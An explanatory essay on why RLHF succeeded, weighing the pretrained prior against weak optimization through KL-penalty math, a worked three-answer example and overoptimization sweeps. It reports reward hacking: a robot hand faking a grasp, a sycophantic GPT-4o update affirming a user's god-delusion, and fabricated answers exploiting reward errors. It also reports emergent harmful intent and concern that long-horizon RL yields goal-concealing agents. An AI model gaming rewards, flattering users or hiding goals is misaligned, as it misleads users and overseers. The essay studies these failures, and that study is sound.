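# Telling the influence of the pretrained prior apart from weak optimization in explanations of RLHF's success

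## What are the two explanations of why RLHF worked?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI, Anthropic and others used RLHF to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

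Many people who wrote about AI risk in the 2010s expected training like RLHF to go badly, because a system optimizing an imperfect score tends to exploit the score's errors. On the whole, the resulting assistants behaved better than that. The prior-anchoring explanation is that the trained model stayed close to a pretrained model that was already mostly well behaved. The weak-optimization explanation is that training never optimized the score hard enough for its errors to matter. Both can be true, and some researchers accept both, but they call for different precautions. Developers who choose their pretraining text well have some room to optimize the reward harder if the pretrained model accounts for most of the success. But if weak optimization accounts for most of it, good text gives them little extra room, and longer training will cause problems.

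### How RLHF works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of books, web pages, code and forum conversations. The resulting base model has no fixed character. It continues a politician's speech in the politician's style and a forum argument in the style of the people arguing, and it can also write the assistant's lines in a dialogue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method that turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant without further training, by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

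Developers usually do supervised fine-tuning (SFT) next, training the base model on example responses of the kind they want. RLHF usually starts from the resulting model. Developers then collect the comparisons and fit the reward model, which takes a response and returns a number called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality it stands in for, such as honesty or usefulness, which nobody can measure directly at the scale that training needs.

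In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most versions also charge the model for moving away from a frozen copy of the model it started as, the reference model. Training maximizes

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where x is a response written by the model in training, r(x) is its proxy reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over π's own responses of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). It is zero when the two models agree. If π always gives one response to which π₀ assigned a probability of 1%, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The KL coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

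Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, say the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the language model producing such responses.

Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against a reward model, but without changing the language model. The reference model generates n responses, and the user sees the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimization.

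### Why people expected worse

The worry about imperfect objectives is older than language models. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* opens with a 2019 interview in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared a highly intelligent machine with the wrong objective to a chess opponent humanity could not beat. Milder cases are called specification gaming, in which a system satisfies an objective as written but not as intended. Kwa and colleagues cite a well-known example in which an agent got a high score in a boat-racing video game without finishing the course. The problem also occurs when people judge the behavior. A simulated robot hand, trained from human comparisons without a pretrained model, learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have grasped it.

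In RLHF the corresponding failure is overoptimization, which means raising the proxy reward until the true reward falls. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how this usually happens. The training reward looks healthy, but the gains come from parts of the reward model that correspond to nothing in real use. This happened in production in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything a user said. In one exchange, which Lambert's *Lecture 9* reproduces, the model endorsed a user's feeling of being a god and a prophet. The training run had looked fine on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update within days of its release.

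So the success to be explained is partial. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the persisting misbehaviour of current systems mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, on tasks whose results are hard to check. It does not find coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage in that misbehaviour. Models have mostly not gone to the extreme of pursuing their score by means that no decent person would consider.

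### Prior anchoring

One explanation credits the pretrained model. In text written by people, answers that look well reasoned are more often right than answers that don't. Raters reward answers for looking well reasoned, which is easy to fake, but a model that still writes roughly as people do inherits the correlation, so this reward also makes its answers somewhat more likely to be right. Optimization breaks the correlation only when it pushes the model toward responses that people rarely write, where answers look well reasoned without being right.

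Part of this can be made mathematically exact. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximizing the objective above amounts to Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a prior belief in the light of evidence. Suppose for convenience that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that response x meets the standard the reward expresses. Let the reference model π₀ be the prior over responses. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the distribution over responses given that the standard is met, is proportional to π₀(x)·exp(r(x)). When β is 1, the RLHF objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the model in training and this posterior, so maximizing the objective brings the model as close as possible to the posterior. For other values of β, the posterior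 uses r(x)/β in place of r(x).

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that, on this reading, β determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence. With a weak penalty, the reward counts as near-certain evidence, and with a strong one, the update is modest.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the prior. Suppose β is 1 and an exploitative response, such as a confident fabrication, gets 2 points more reward than an honest one. The update multiplies the odds of the fabrication by exp(2), about 7.4. With this same reward error, if the reference model fabricated once in a hundred responses, the updated model does so about seven times in a hundred, but if it fabricated once in a million, the updated model does so about seven times in a million. The theorem doesn't establish whether any real model's prior looks like the second case. It also describes the optimum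 of the objective, which a training run may never reach.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose what the prior might contain. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training (everything after pretraining, including RLHF) selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. An example in one area can therefore change the weight on a whole character and affect behaviour everywhere, whereas the formula of Korbak and colleagues reweights individual responses.

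Part of the evidence for this comes from odd results about generalization. Models trained to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code also began, in unrelated conversations, to express a wish to harm people. This broad effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the examples imply about the writer, since someone who slips flaws into a client's code is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is merely obliging. They also cite a direction that researchers found in models' internal activity, which separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful professional people.

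In the strongest version of the prior-anchoring explanation, the RLHF ratings merely selected a decent character that the base model could already simulate. Raters saw only a small fraction of the situations in which people now use these models, and a reward model fitted to that fraction could not have specified good conduct in the rest. On this account, the models behave well in those other situations because the character does.

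Marks and colleagues judge a strict version of the account, on which fine-tuning only conditions the base model on new evidence, to be somewhat too strong. One of their own experiments counts against it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in the user's voice in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, and had the model continue the text with the result. In the example they print, heads led to a harmless probability problem and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs, the underlying base model stayed near even odds. Post-training evidently gave the model a preference that shows even when it is not writing the Assistant's lines, and conditioning on the Assistant's character alone would not obviously do that.

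The Cosmos Institute essay makes a broader and looser case. It argues that a model cannot learn to predict human text without learning what people count as a promise, an excuse or a fair answer, so pretraining leaves a "normative prior" within which post-training selects. It interprets the bad conduct of recent models, such as bluffing and cutting corners under pressure, as also inherited from people. The essay says its view would be refuted if, for example, post-training could align a system that had never learned from anything human-made as readily as it aligns a language model. This is a fair test of whether pretraining contributes anything, but it does little to distinguish the essay's view from the weak-optimization explanation, whose supporters can agree that pretraining contributes a great deal and still deny that it protects a model from a faulty reward.

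A serious objection to all of this is that the text that teaches a model decency also teaches it how people flatter, bluff and persuade, and which mistakes a hurried judge is likely to make. A pretrained model may therefore find the raters' weaknesses sooner than a model trained from scratch. The robot hand had to find its trick by trial and error, whereas a language model has read thousands of descriptions of similar tricks.

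### Weak optimization

The other explanation is that optimization was too weak to exploit the reward model's errors. The language model starts out producing responses much like those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are roughly right. To find responses that score far higher than they deserve, training has to move away from these, which takes samples and training steps. On this explanation, developers stopped before training got that far. The assistants would then have behaved well because their training runs ended early enough, and the pretrained model's decency would not protect a run that went on ten times as long.

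Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came close to saying this in remarks reproduced by Willison (2024). He called the reward model a "vibe check", a stand-in for correct answers based on what raters tend to like, and said that nobody can run RLHF for too long because the model quickly learns to game it. The Decoder reported that he contrasted RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played against itself to maximize wins. Winning is the real objective in Go, so more optimization kept helping. If DeepMind had instead asked people to pick the better-looking of two boards about 100,000 times and fitted a reward model to their choices, AlphaGo would have had a proxy to exploit. Karpathy was complaining about a bottleneck rather than explaining why assistants behave well, but the explanation follows easily from his remarks. If developers have to stop RLHF early,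 the models they release have not been optimized for long. He was writing in 2024, before developers trained heavily on problems with automatically checkable answers.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the idea as an explanation for the safety of current models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning only draw out a persona the base model already contains, and that this was still largely the field's situation when he wrote. He thinks enough training on tasks with long-run consequences, such as running a business, would instead produce a coherent agent with its own goals and a motive to conceal them. In early 2024 he put the chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10%, and he has since lowered it to 1 to 5%. His estimate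 for long-horizon reinforcement learning was 20 to 25%, and he still considers it the most worrying route.

Hubinger's argument is about goals and agents, and in it he says little about errors in a reward model. He also combines the two explanations, since in his account the base model's persona survives because the training is light. No author quoted here defends weak optimization as a complete explanation without any help from the pretrained model, and it would be hard to do so for a reason given below.

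The quality of the reward also matters. Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. People can usually still tell a good response from a bad one, which keeps the errors in their feedback small or at least easy to find. An accurate reward would delay exploitation regardless of the base model or the strength of optimization, so an experiment to separate the two explanations has to use the same reward model throughout.

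### Two senses of anchoring

When people say a model stayed anchored to its pretrained state, they may mean that the KL penalty pulled it back during training. They may also mean that the starting point limited where training took the model, even with nothing pulling it back. People conflate the two, partly because the Bayesian interpretation puts both into one formula.

Two lines of evidence suggest that the KL penalty is the less important restraint. The practical evidence comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and several colleagues, which notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a given KL divergence from its starting point. Training with the penalty yields more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but no more true reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for the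 reinforcement learning step, also limits each update with its own KL term, so removing the penalty from the objective does not leave the model unconstrained.

The other is theoretical. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence can fail to guarantee good conduct. They split the proxy reward into true quality and error, and assume that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Consider a model that behaves like the reference model except that it gives a response with a reward above some large threshold t slightly more often, a fraction c/t of the time. Its average reward rises by about c, while its KL divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero as t grows. Such a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, and be no better in true quality.

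The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but a model using the best of them 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. Light-tailed error permits a guarantee only if error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they are not. They conclude that the KL term cannot by itself explain why RLHF has succeeded with faulty rewards.

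That conclusion is evidence against anchoring by penalty but not against anchoring by starting point, which works through two mechanisms that don't depend on β. The first is that a model in reinforcement learning learns only from responses it writes. Hubinger describes the process as a blind search through the prior until something scores well, and a strategy that the starting model would produce once in a trillion attempts will in practice never earn a reward. The second, described by Marks and colleagues, is that a network that can already simulate a helpful person will fit the training data more easily by reusing that ability than by building a new one.

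The two senses also differ in what the model is anchored to. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, which is usually the SFT checkpoint and so already some way from the base model. The prior-anchoring explanation, in the form that Marks and colleagues or Cosmos Institute would recognize, is about the base model, so it depends on the starting-point sense.

### Where the explanations come apart

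Weak optimization can explain why models did not exploit their rewards, but not why they were good to begin with. A run of zero steps exploits nothing and leaves the model as pretraining and SFT made it. Had the internet consisted mostly of threats and fraud, a small amount of RLHF would have left much of that in place. Crediting weak optimization therefore also assumes a decent starting model. Crediting the prior likewise assumes limited optimization, because unlimited optimization would override even a decent prior. In the formula of Korbak and colleagues, a large enough advantage in reward, or a small enough β, outweighs any nonzero prior probability.

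The two explanations still disagree about the breakdown point, the amount of optimization at which behaviour starts to get worse. An experimenter could test this with two base models of equal ability, one of which leans more towards flattery and bluff because its pretraining text was different. Both would get the same SFT data and the same reward model, and the experimenter would then optimize them harder and harder. If prior anchoring is the main explanation, the model with the worse habits should start to deteriorate sooner. If weak optimization is the main explanation, both should start to deteriorate at about the same point, because the reward model's errors and the optimization pressure on it determine that point. On either explanation, the models may begin at different levels of good behaviour and may still differ when training ends, so comparing the finished assistants can't settle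 the matter. The experimenter has to find each model's breakdown point.

The Bayesian formula gives an idea of how large the shift could be. An exploitative response becomes more likely than the honest one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the odds against it in the reference model. The threshold is about 4.6 for a reference model that gives the exploitative response one time in a hundred, and about 13.8 for one that gives it one time in a million, so the second model withstands three times the optimization pressure. A supporter of weak optimization can accept this arithmetic and reply that flattery and bluffing are about equally common in every large collection of human text, so the base models in use would all start to favor exploitative responses at nearly the same pressure.

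## What does changing the KL coefficient change?

The easiest way to look for a breakdown point is a KL sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in the KL coefficient β. This coefficient weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model against the reward, so lowering it both lets the model drift and strengthens optimization of the proxy reward. Checking whether behaviour gets worse as β falls is therefore not a clear test of prior anchoring, because a supporter of either explanation can account for any result.

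Descriptions of β often contain both readings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a large β as penalizing drift strongly and a small β as permitting more aggressive reward optimization. The optimum of the objective shows that these are the same effect.

### The optimum of the objective

For a given prompt, training maximizes

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

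over all possible models π, with π₀ again the reference model. The claim is that the best model is the posterior of Korbak and colleagues,

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

To prove it, take any model π and write out its KL divergence from π*. By definition this is the average, over π's responses, of log π(x) − log π*(x). Substituting the formula for π* gives

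KL(π, π*) = KL(π, π₀) − E[r(x)]/β + log Z

and multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β · log Z is the same for every π, and KL(π, π*) is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So the objective reaches its maximum, β · log Z, only at π*.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls π* the reward-tilted reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives π* with a Lagrange multiplier and similarly describes it as the base model preserved and tilted by the reward. The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory and statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman also remarks that researchers who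 fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently. The Bayesian reading of RLHF by Korbak and colleagues is one of these rediscoveries.

The proof works only if Z is finite. A reward with an upper limit guarantees this, but a heavy-tailed one does not, which is why Kwa and colleagues could construct models with enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence. The discussion below assumes that the reward has an upper limit.

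### Two derivatives

It helps to replace β with λ = 1/β, the strength of the tilt. At λ = 0 the optimum is the reference model itself, and as λ grows the optimum shifts towards high-scoring responses. Write π_λ for the optimum at strength λ. Its logarithm is

log π_λ(x) = log π₀(x) + λ·r(x) − log Z.

Z also depends on λ. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the sum over x of r(x) · π₀(x) · exp(λ·r(x)), divided by Z, which is the average reward E[r] under π_λ. The derivative of log π_λ(x) is therefore r(x) − E[r]. As λ rises, a response becomes more likely if its reward is above the current average and less likely if it is below.

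From this follows the rate of change of the average of anything one might measure about the responses, such as their length or their honesty. If f(x) is the quantity measured, then

dE[f]/dλ = E[f(x) · (r(x) − E[r])] = Cov(f, r),

the covariance of f with the proxy reward under the current model. For f = r, the covariance of the reward with itself is its variance:

dE[r]/dλ = Var(r).

For the distance from the reference model, the formula for log π_λ gives KL(π_λ, π₀) = λ·E[r] − log Z. The first term contributes E[r] + λ·Var(r) to the derivative and the second takes away E[r], leaving

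dKL/dλ = λ · Var(r).

These are standard results. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the first by differentiating log Z twice, and *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves the second for models that control simulated robots.

A variance is never negative, so neither the average proxy reward nor the KL divergence can fall as λ rises, and both increase unless every response gets the same reward. Both derivatives contain the same variance, so changing λ can't raise one quantity without raising the other. Dividing the first derivative by the second gives 1/λ, which is β. At coefficient β, the last small increase in KL divergence therefore raised the average proxy reward by β points per nat. With many prompts, the same formulas hold with the variance within each prompt averaged over the prompts.

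For small λ, the gain in reward is roughly λ times the variance of the reward under the reference model, while the KL divergence is roughly half of λ² times that variance, as *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) also derives. Doubling a small λ therefore roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the KL divergence. Each quantity still determines the other, so someone who knows the reference model, the reward function and the KL divergence can work out the proxy reward achieved without knowing β.

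The covariance formula also describes how overoptimization begins. Let f be the true reward. Its average rises with λ as long as the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the current model, and falls once the correlation becomes negative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from simulated traffic, where optimizing a proxy made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, and the proxy matched the true reward well only for typical human driving.

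Errors in the reward also matter more as λ increases. Dong and colleagues suppose that a learned score is wrong by at most ε on every response, and compare the model tilted by this score with the one tilted by the correct score. The probabilities the two models give to any set of responses can differ by at most ½(exp(2λε) − 1). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.11 at λ = 1 and 0.61 at λ = 4. The actual difference may be far smaller, but the bound depends on the same λ as the distance and the reward.

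### The same knob under other names

Several procedures are equivalent to changing the KL coefficient β, even though they look like independent ways of changing the strength of optimization or the closeness to the reference model.

The simplest way to get the same effect as changing β is to multiply the reward by a constant. If a developer triples every score, exp(r/β) becomes exp(3r/β), which is the same as dividing β by three. The two objectives differ only by an overall factor of three, which changes the size of the training steps but not the optimal policy. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human with AI feedback, gives the reward a weight of 1 − β and the penalty a weight of β. Dividing by 1 − β turns this into the usual objective with a coefficient of β/(1 − β), so a setting of 0.2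 corresponds to an ordinary coefficient of 0.25. *Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022) notes a similar near-equivalence between rescaling rewards and rescaling a KL term in a different kind of reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, since Z absorbs it.

The KL coefficient β can also be set indirectly, through a KL target. In early OpenAI experiments applying RLHF to pretrained language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*) found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β during training. At each step, the controller calculated the percentage by which the current KL divergence was above or below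 the target, capped at 20% either way. It then raised or lowered β by a tenth of that percentage. If the KL divergence was 30% above the target, for example, β rose by 2% and kept rising at later steps until the divergence returned to the target. The targets were 6 nats for training the model to write descriptively and 10 nats for making its continuations cheerful.

At the optimum, choosing a KL target is equivalent to choosing β, because the KL divergence increases steadily with λ and each reachable target corresponds to exactly one β. A sweep over KL targets therefore visits the same models as a sweep over β, and does not separate closeness from optimization. Tripling the reward under a controller that holds the KL target fixed would not change the resulting model, because β would triple as well. Lambert reports that practitioners have since returned to small fixed coefficients, and that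 many recipes for training on checkable problems use no KL penalty.

Moving the reference model can also have the same effect as lowering β, though less obviously. Suppose a run reaches its optimum, and the developer then makes the trained model the new reference and trains again with the same β. The second run multiplies each response's probability by exp(r(x)/β) again, so it ends at π₀(x) · exp(2r(x)/β), after normalization. A single run from the original reference with half the β would have ended there too. *DreOPD* (2026) describes another variant, a procedure that exaggerates the difference between a trained model and its reference. Multiplying the difference in log-probability by k has the same result as dividing β by k.

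All of this concerns optima, which a finite training run may not reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference model after each round with a schedule that kept the first reference and used β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third, and so on. The two have the same optimum in every round if the earlier rounds converged. In practice, the schedule did better than a fixed β, but the resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the model near the good region it found in the previous round, which the schedule doesn't do. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for one small model by sampling from the reference and reweighting the samples. Their trained models fell well short of it after two million episodes, though more training closed most of the gap.

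### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a question in only three ways. An honest answer has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. An evasive answer has 0 for both. An exploiting answer, such as a confident fabrication with invented references, has a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of −5. The reference model gives these answers with probabilities 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001.

It is natural to assume a large reward error on a rare answer, because raters rarely see the responses that the reference model rarely writes. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyses a case with three options in which raters compare the first with the second a thousand times and the first with the third only once. The first option is better, but a noisy rater prefers the third with probability 0.27. If that happens, standard reward-model training, run to completion, puts the third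 option infinitely far ahead because of a single comparison.

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by exp(1), exp(0) and exp(3), which gives 1.631, 0.399 and 0.020. Dividing these by their sum, 2.050, gives 0.796, 0.195 and 0.010. The average true value is 0.796 × 1 − 0.0098 × 5, or about 0.75. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| β | Honest | Evasive | Exploiting | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | True value |
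|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.796 | 0.195 | 0.010 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.847 | 0.076 | 0.077 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.002 | 0.831 | 2.66 | 5.36 | −3.99 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as β decreases through the table, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. The true value improves at first, mainly because honest answers replace evasive ones. It peaks at about 0.75 near β = 0.92, returns to the reference model's level by about β = 0.56, and then falls sharply. At β = 0.5 the model answers honestly more often than at any other setting in the table, but its true value is already below the reference model's because one answer in thirteen is a fabrication.

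Prior anchoring attributes the collapse to the model's drift from the reference model, which almost never fabricates. At β = 1, the trained model has moved 0.11 nats and still answers much as the reference does, with more honesty and less evasion. At β = 0.25, the penalty is too weak to keep it close to the reference. The model drifts more than 5 nats, and five in six of its answers are of a kind that the reference gives once in a thousand times. On this account, the model's good behaviour came from the reference model and disappeared when the model moved away from it.

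A supporter of weak optimization would point to the reward model's one bad error, a score of 3 for a fabricated answer worth −5. At β = 1 the optimization is gentle, and that score multiplies the fabrication's weight by about 20, too little to make it common. At β = 0.25 the same score multiplies its weight by exp(12), about 163,000. The reward model has the same error in both cases, but the error does little harm until optimization is strong enough to exploit it.

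Both accounts describe the table correctly. Before normalization, the weight on the exploiting answer is 0.001 · exp(3/β). The first account emphasizes the 0.001 and the second emphasizes the exponential, but the model's behaviour depends on their product. Using a reference model that fabricates at a different rate would change the 0.001, whereas a sweep over β holds it fixed.

### Why a sweep cannot separate the explanations

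The example is what statisticians call an identification problem, in which two hypotheses predict the same data no matter how much is collected.

Let c stand for closeness to the reference model, measured by the KL divergence, and p for the amount of optimization, measured by λ or by the proxy reward gained. Suppose that behaviour B depends on both through some unknown function, B = f(c, p). The explanations differ in whether f depends almost entirely on c or almost entirely on p. To tell which is right, a researcher needs to see one variable change while the other stays fixed.

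A sweep shows neither, because each run's β sets both quantities, so the researcher observes f only at the points (c(β), p(β)). These points lie on a single curve, along which c and p move together, so p = g(c) for some invertible function g. Let F(c) be the behaviour that the sweep records at each distance. One function that fits every run is f(c, p) = F(c), which depends only on the distance. Another is f(c, p) = F(g⁻¹(p)), where g⁻¹(p) is the distance that goes with p on the curve, and this function depends only on the amount of optimization. Any weighted average of the two also fits, as does any of these plus a term that is zero wherever p = g(c). More runs, more closely spaced values of β and better measurements of behaviour would make F more precise, but they would not help the researcher choose between these functions.

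The textbook version of this problem is perfect collinearity. Someone who tries to predict people's weight from their height in centimetres and their height in inches can't tell how much each contributes, because the second is always the first divided by 2.54. Infinitely many pairs of coefficients give identical predictions. In a KL sweep, the relation between KL divergence and λ is curved, so a linear regression of behaviour on both will return two definite coefficients, perhaps with small standard errors. These may mislead, because they are definite only under the assumption that behaviour depends linearly on each variable. A different assumption, for instance that behaviour depends on the square of λ, would attribute different amounts to each variable, and the sweep has no data off the curve for choosing between the assumptions.

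Real runs scatter around the curve, as Ziegler and colleagues' runs with different seeds did. This scatter is of limited help because the researcher didn't choose which runs would drift further, and whatever made one drift, such as an early discovery of a high-scoring phrase, may also have affected its behaviour directly.

A further difficulty matters more for the prior-anchoring explanation. Persona selection is a claim about the base model, and every run in a sweep starts from the same one. The sweep changes how close the trained model stays to the reference model, together with how much it is optimized, but it doesn't change the quality of the reference model. The effect of that quality can't be estimated from the sweep, just as a regression can't separate the effect of a variable that never changes from the constant term. So even if someone could show that closeness, rather than optimization,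 accounts for the results of a sweep, this would establish that the penalty helped but would be little evidence about whether good pretraining text did.

The literature shows how easily explanations based on the prior and on weak optimization can be interchanged. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for their KL penalty. One was to keep the model within the range where the reward model was valid, so that it wouldn't exploit the reward model's errors. Another was that they had asked raters to judge only style, so they relied on the penalty, and therefore on the reference model, to keep the text coherent and on topic. They used one coefficient for both purposes. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses KL divergence to measure both how far a model has moved from its reference and, under the name "optimization distance", how much optimization has taken place. Using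 one measure for both is reasonable unless the question is which of them made the model worse.

Dong and colleagues report a case outside language models, on a simulated manipulation task. Two earlier methods with a fixed tilt fell from over 80% success to almost none, while their own method, which adjusts the KL weight to stay within a budget, remained stable. They describe the benefit both as not destroying the pretrained policy and as limiting how far errors in the learned score can move it. Their experiments don't favor either description, and they didn't need to choose between them for their purposes.

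*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that sweeping the tilt traces the best available tradeoff between reward and KL divergence. It then adds a second control, an exponent on the reference model's probabilities, which moves the optimum off that curve. In the three-answer example, supervised training on honest answers alone would also move the model off the curve. A model that always answered honestly would be 0.51 nats from the reference, almost exactly as far as the β = 0.5 model. Its proxy reward would be 1.00 against 1.08, but its true value would be 1.00 instead of 0.46. In this example, which responses a model moves towards evidently matters more than how far it moves, and a sweep only moves it in the direction set by one reward model.

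### What a sweep can establish

A sweep is still the right way to locate the breakdown point of one base model with one reward model. In the example, it would show that the true value peaks near β = 0.92, at a KL divergence of about 0.13 nats. A developer choosing a coefficient needs to know this, whatever causes the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold. It gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimization increases, and shows that two methods of selecting among sampled responses meet them. If there is only one peak, a few well-chosen runs can narrow down its location. A coarse sweep can easily miss it, and the four rows of the table show only that it lies above β = 0.5.

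In the example, true value rises from 0.60 to 0.75 before it falls. The reference model alone achieves only 0.60, so the improvement must come from the reward. If the curve had fallen from the start, optimizing the reward would only have made that reference model worse. Sweeps can also compare two reward models on the same base model, because then only the reward differs between the two curves. A comparison at equal β is meaningless unless both rewards are on the same scale, which is one reason to follow Ziegler and colleagues, who normalized theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's own responses. KL divergence doesn't depend on the reward's scale, but it does depend on the reference model it is measured from.

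Measured sweeps mostly behave as the formulas suggest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports that the coefficient directly set both the KL divergence and the reward that a small model reached. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the true score depended only on the KL divergence, whichever coefficient had produced it. This regularity makes a breakdown point easier to measure. But because the runs lie close to a single curve, even a careful sweep measures the breakdown point of only one pairing of base model and reward. Finding out how much of that result was due to the base model requires testing a second one.

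## What have KL sweeps found?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of overoptimization in language models. The models were small by current standards, and the paper measured general quality. More recent sweeps have measured safety or honesty. The pretrained prior and weak optimization can each explain nearly all of the results, although a few results count against simple versions of one explanation or the other.

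### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model so that they could measure true reward at every stage of every run. They used a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project and defined the true reward as its "gold" score. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. In most experiments, they then used PPO or best-of-n sampling to optimize a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against one proxy at a time, and recorded the gold score.

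One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" "A sponge" got the highest proxy score among ten sampled answers, with 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. The highest-scoring answer among a hundred was a description of a tornado, which got 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Results for single questions are uneven (the top answer among 30,000, about a pothole, scored well on both), but averages over many questions give smooth curves.

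For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the reference model follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a single sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] for the best of n is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Four samples give 0.64 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10.0. The formula assumes that no two responses tie. If the model always gives the same answer, for example, the divergence is zero for any n.

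Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the gold score of the starting model to zero. These curves fitted their results:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

R is the gold score, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b shrank as the reward model grew, so the peak came at a larger d. For example, raising a/b from 2 to 2.5 would move the peak from a KL of 7.4 nats to 20.1 nats.

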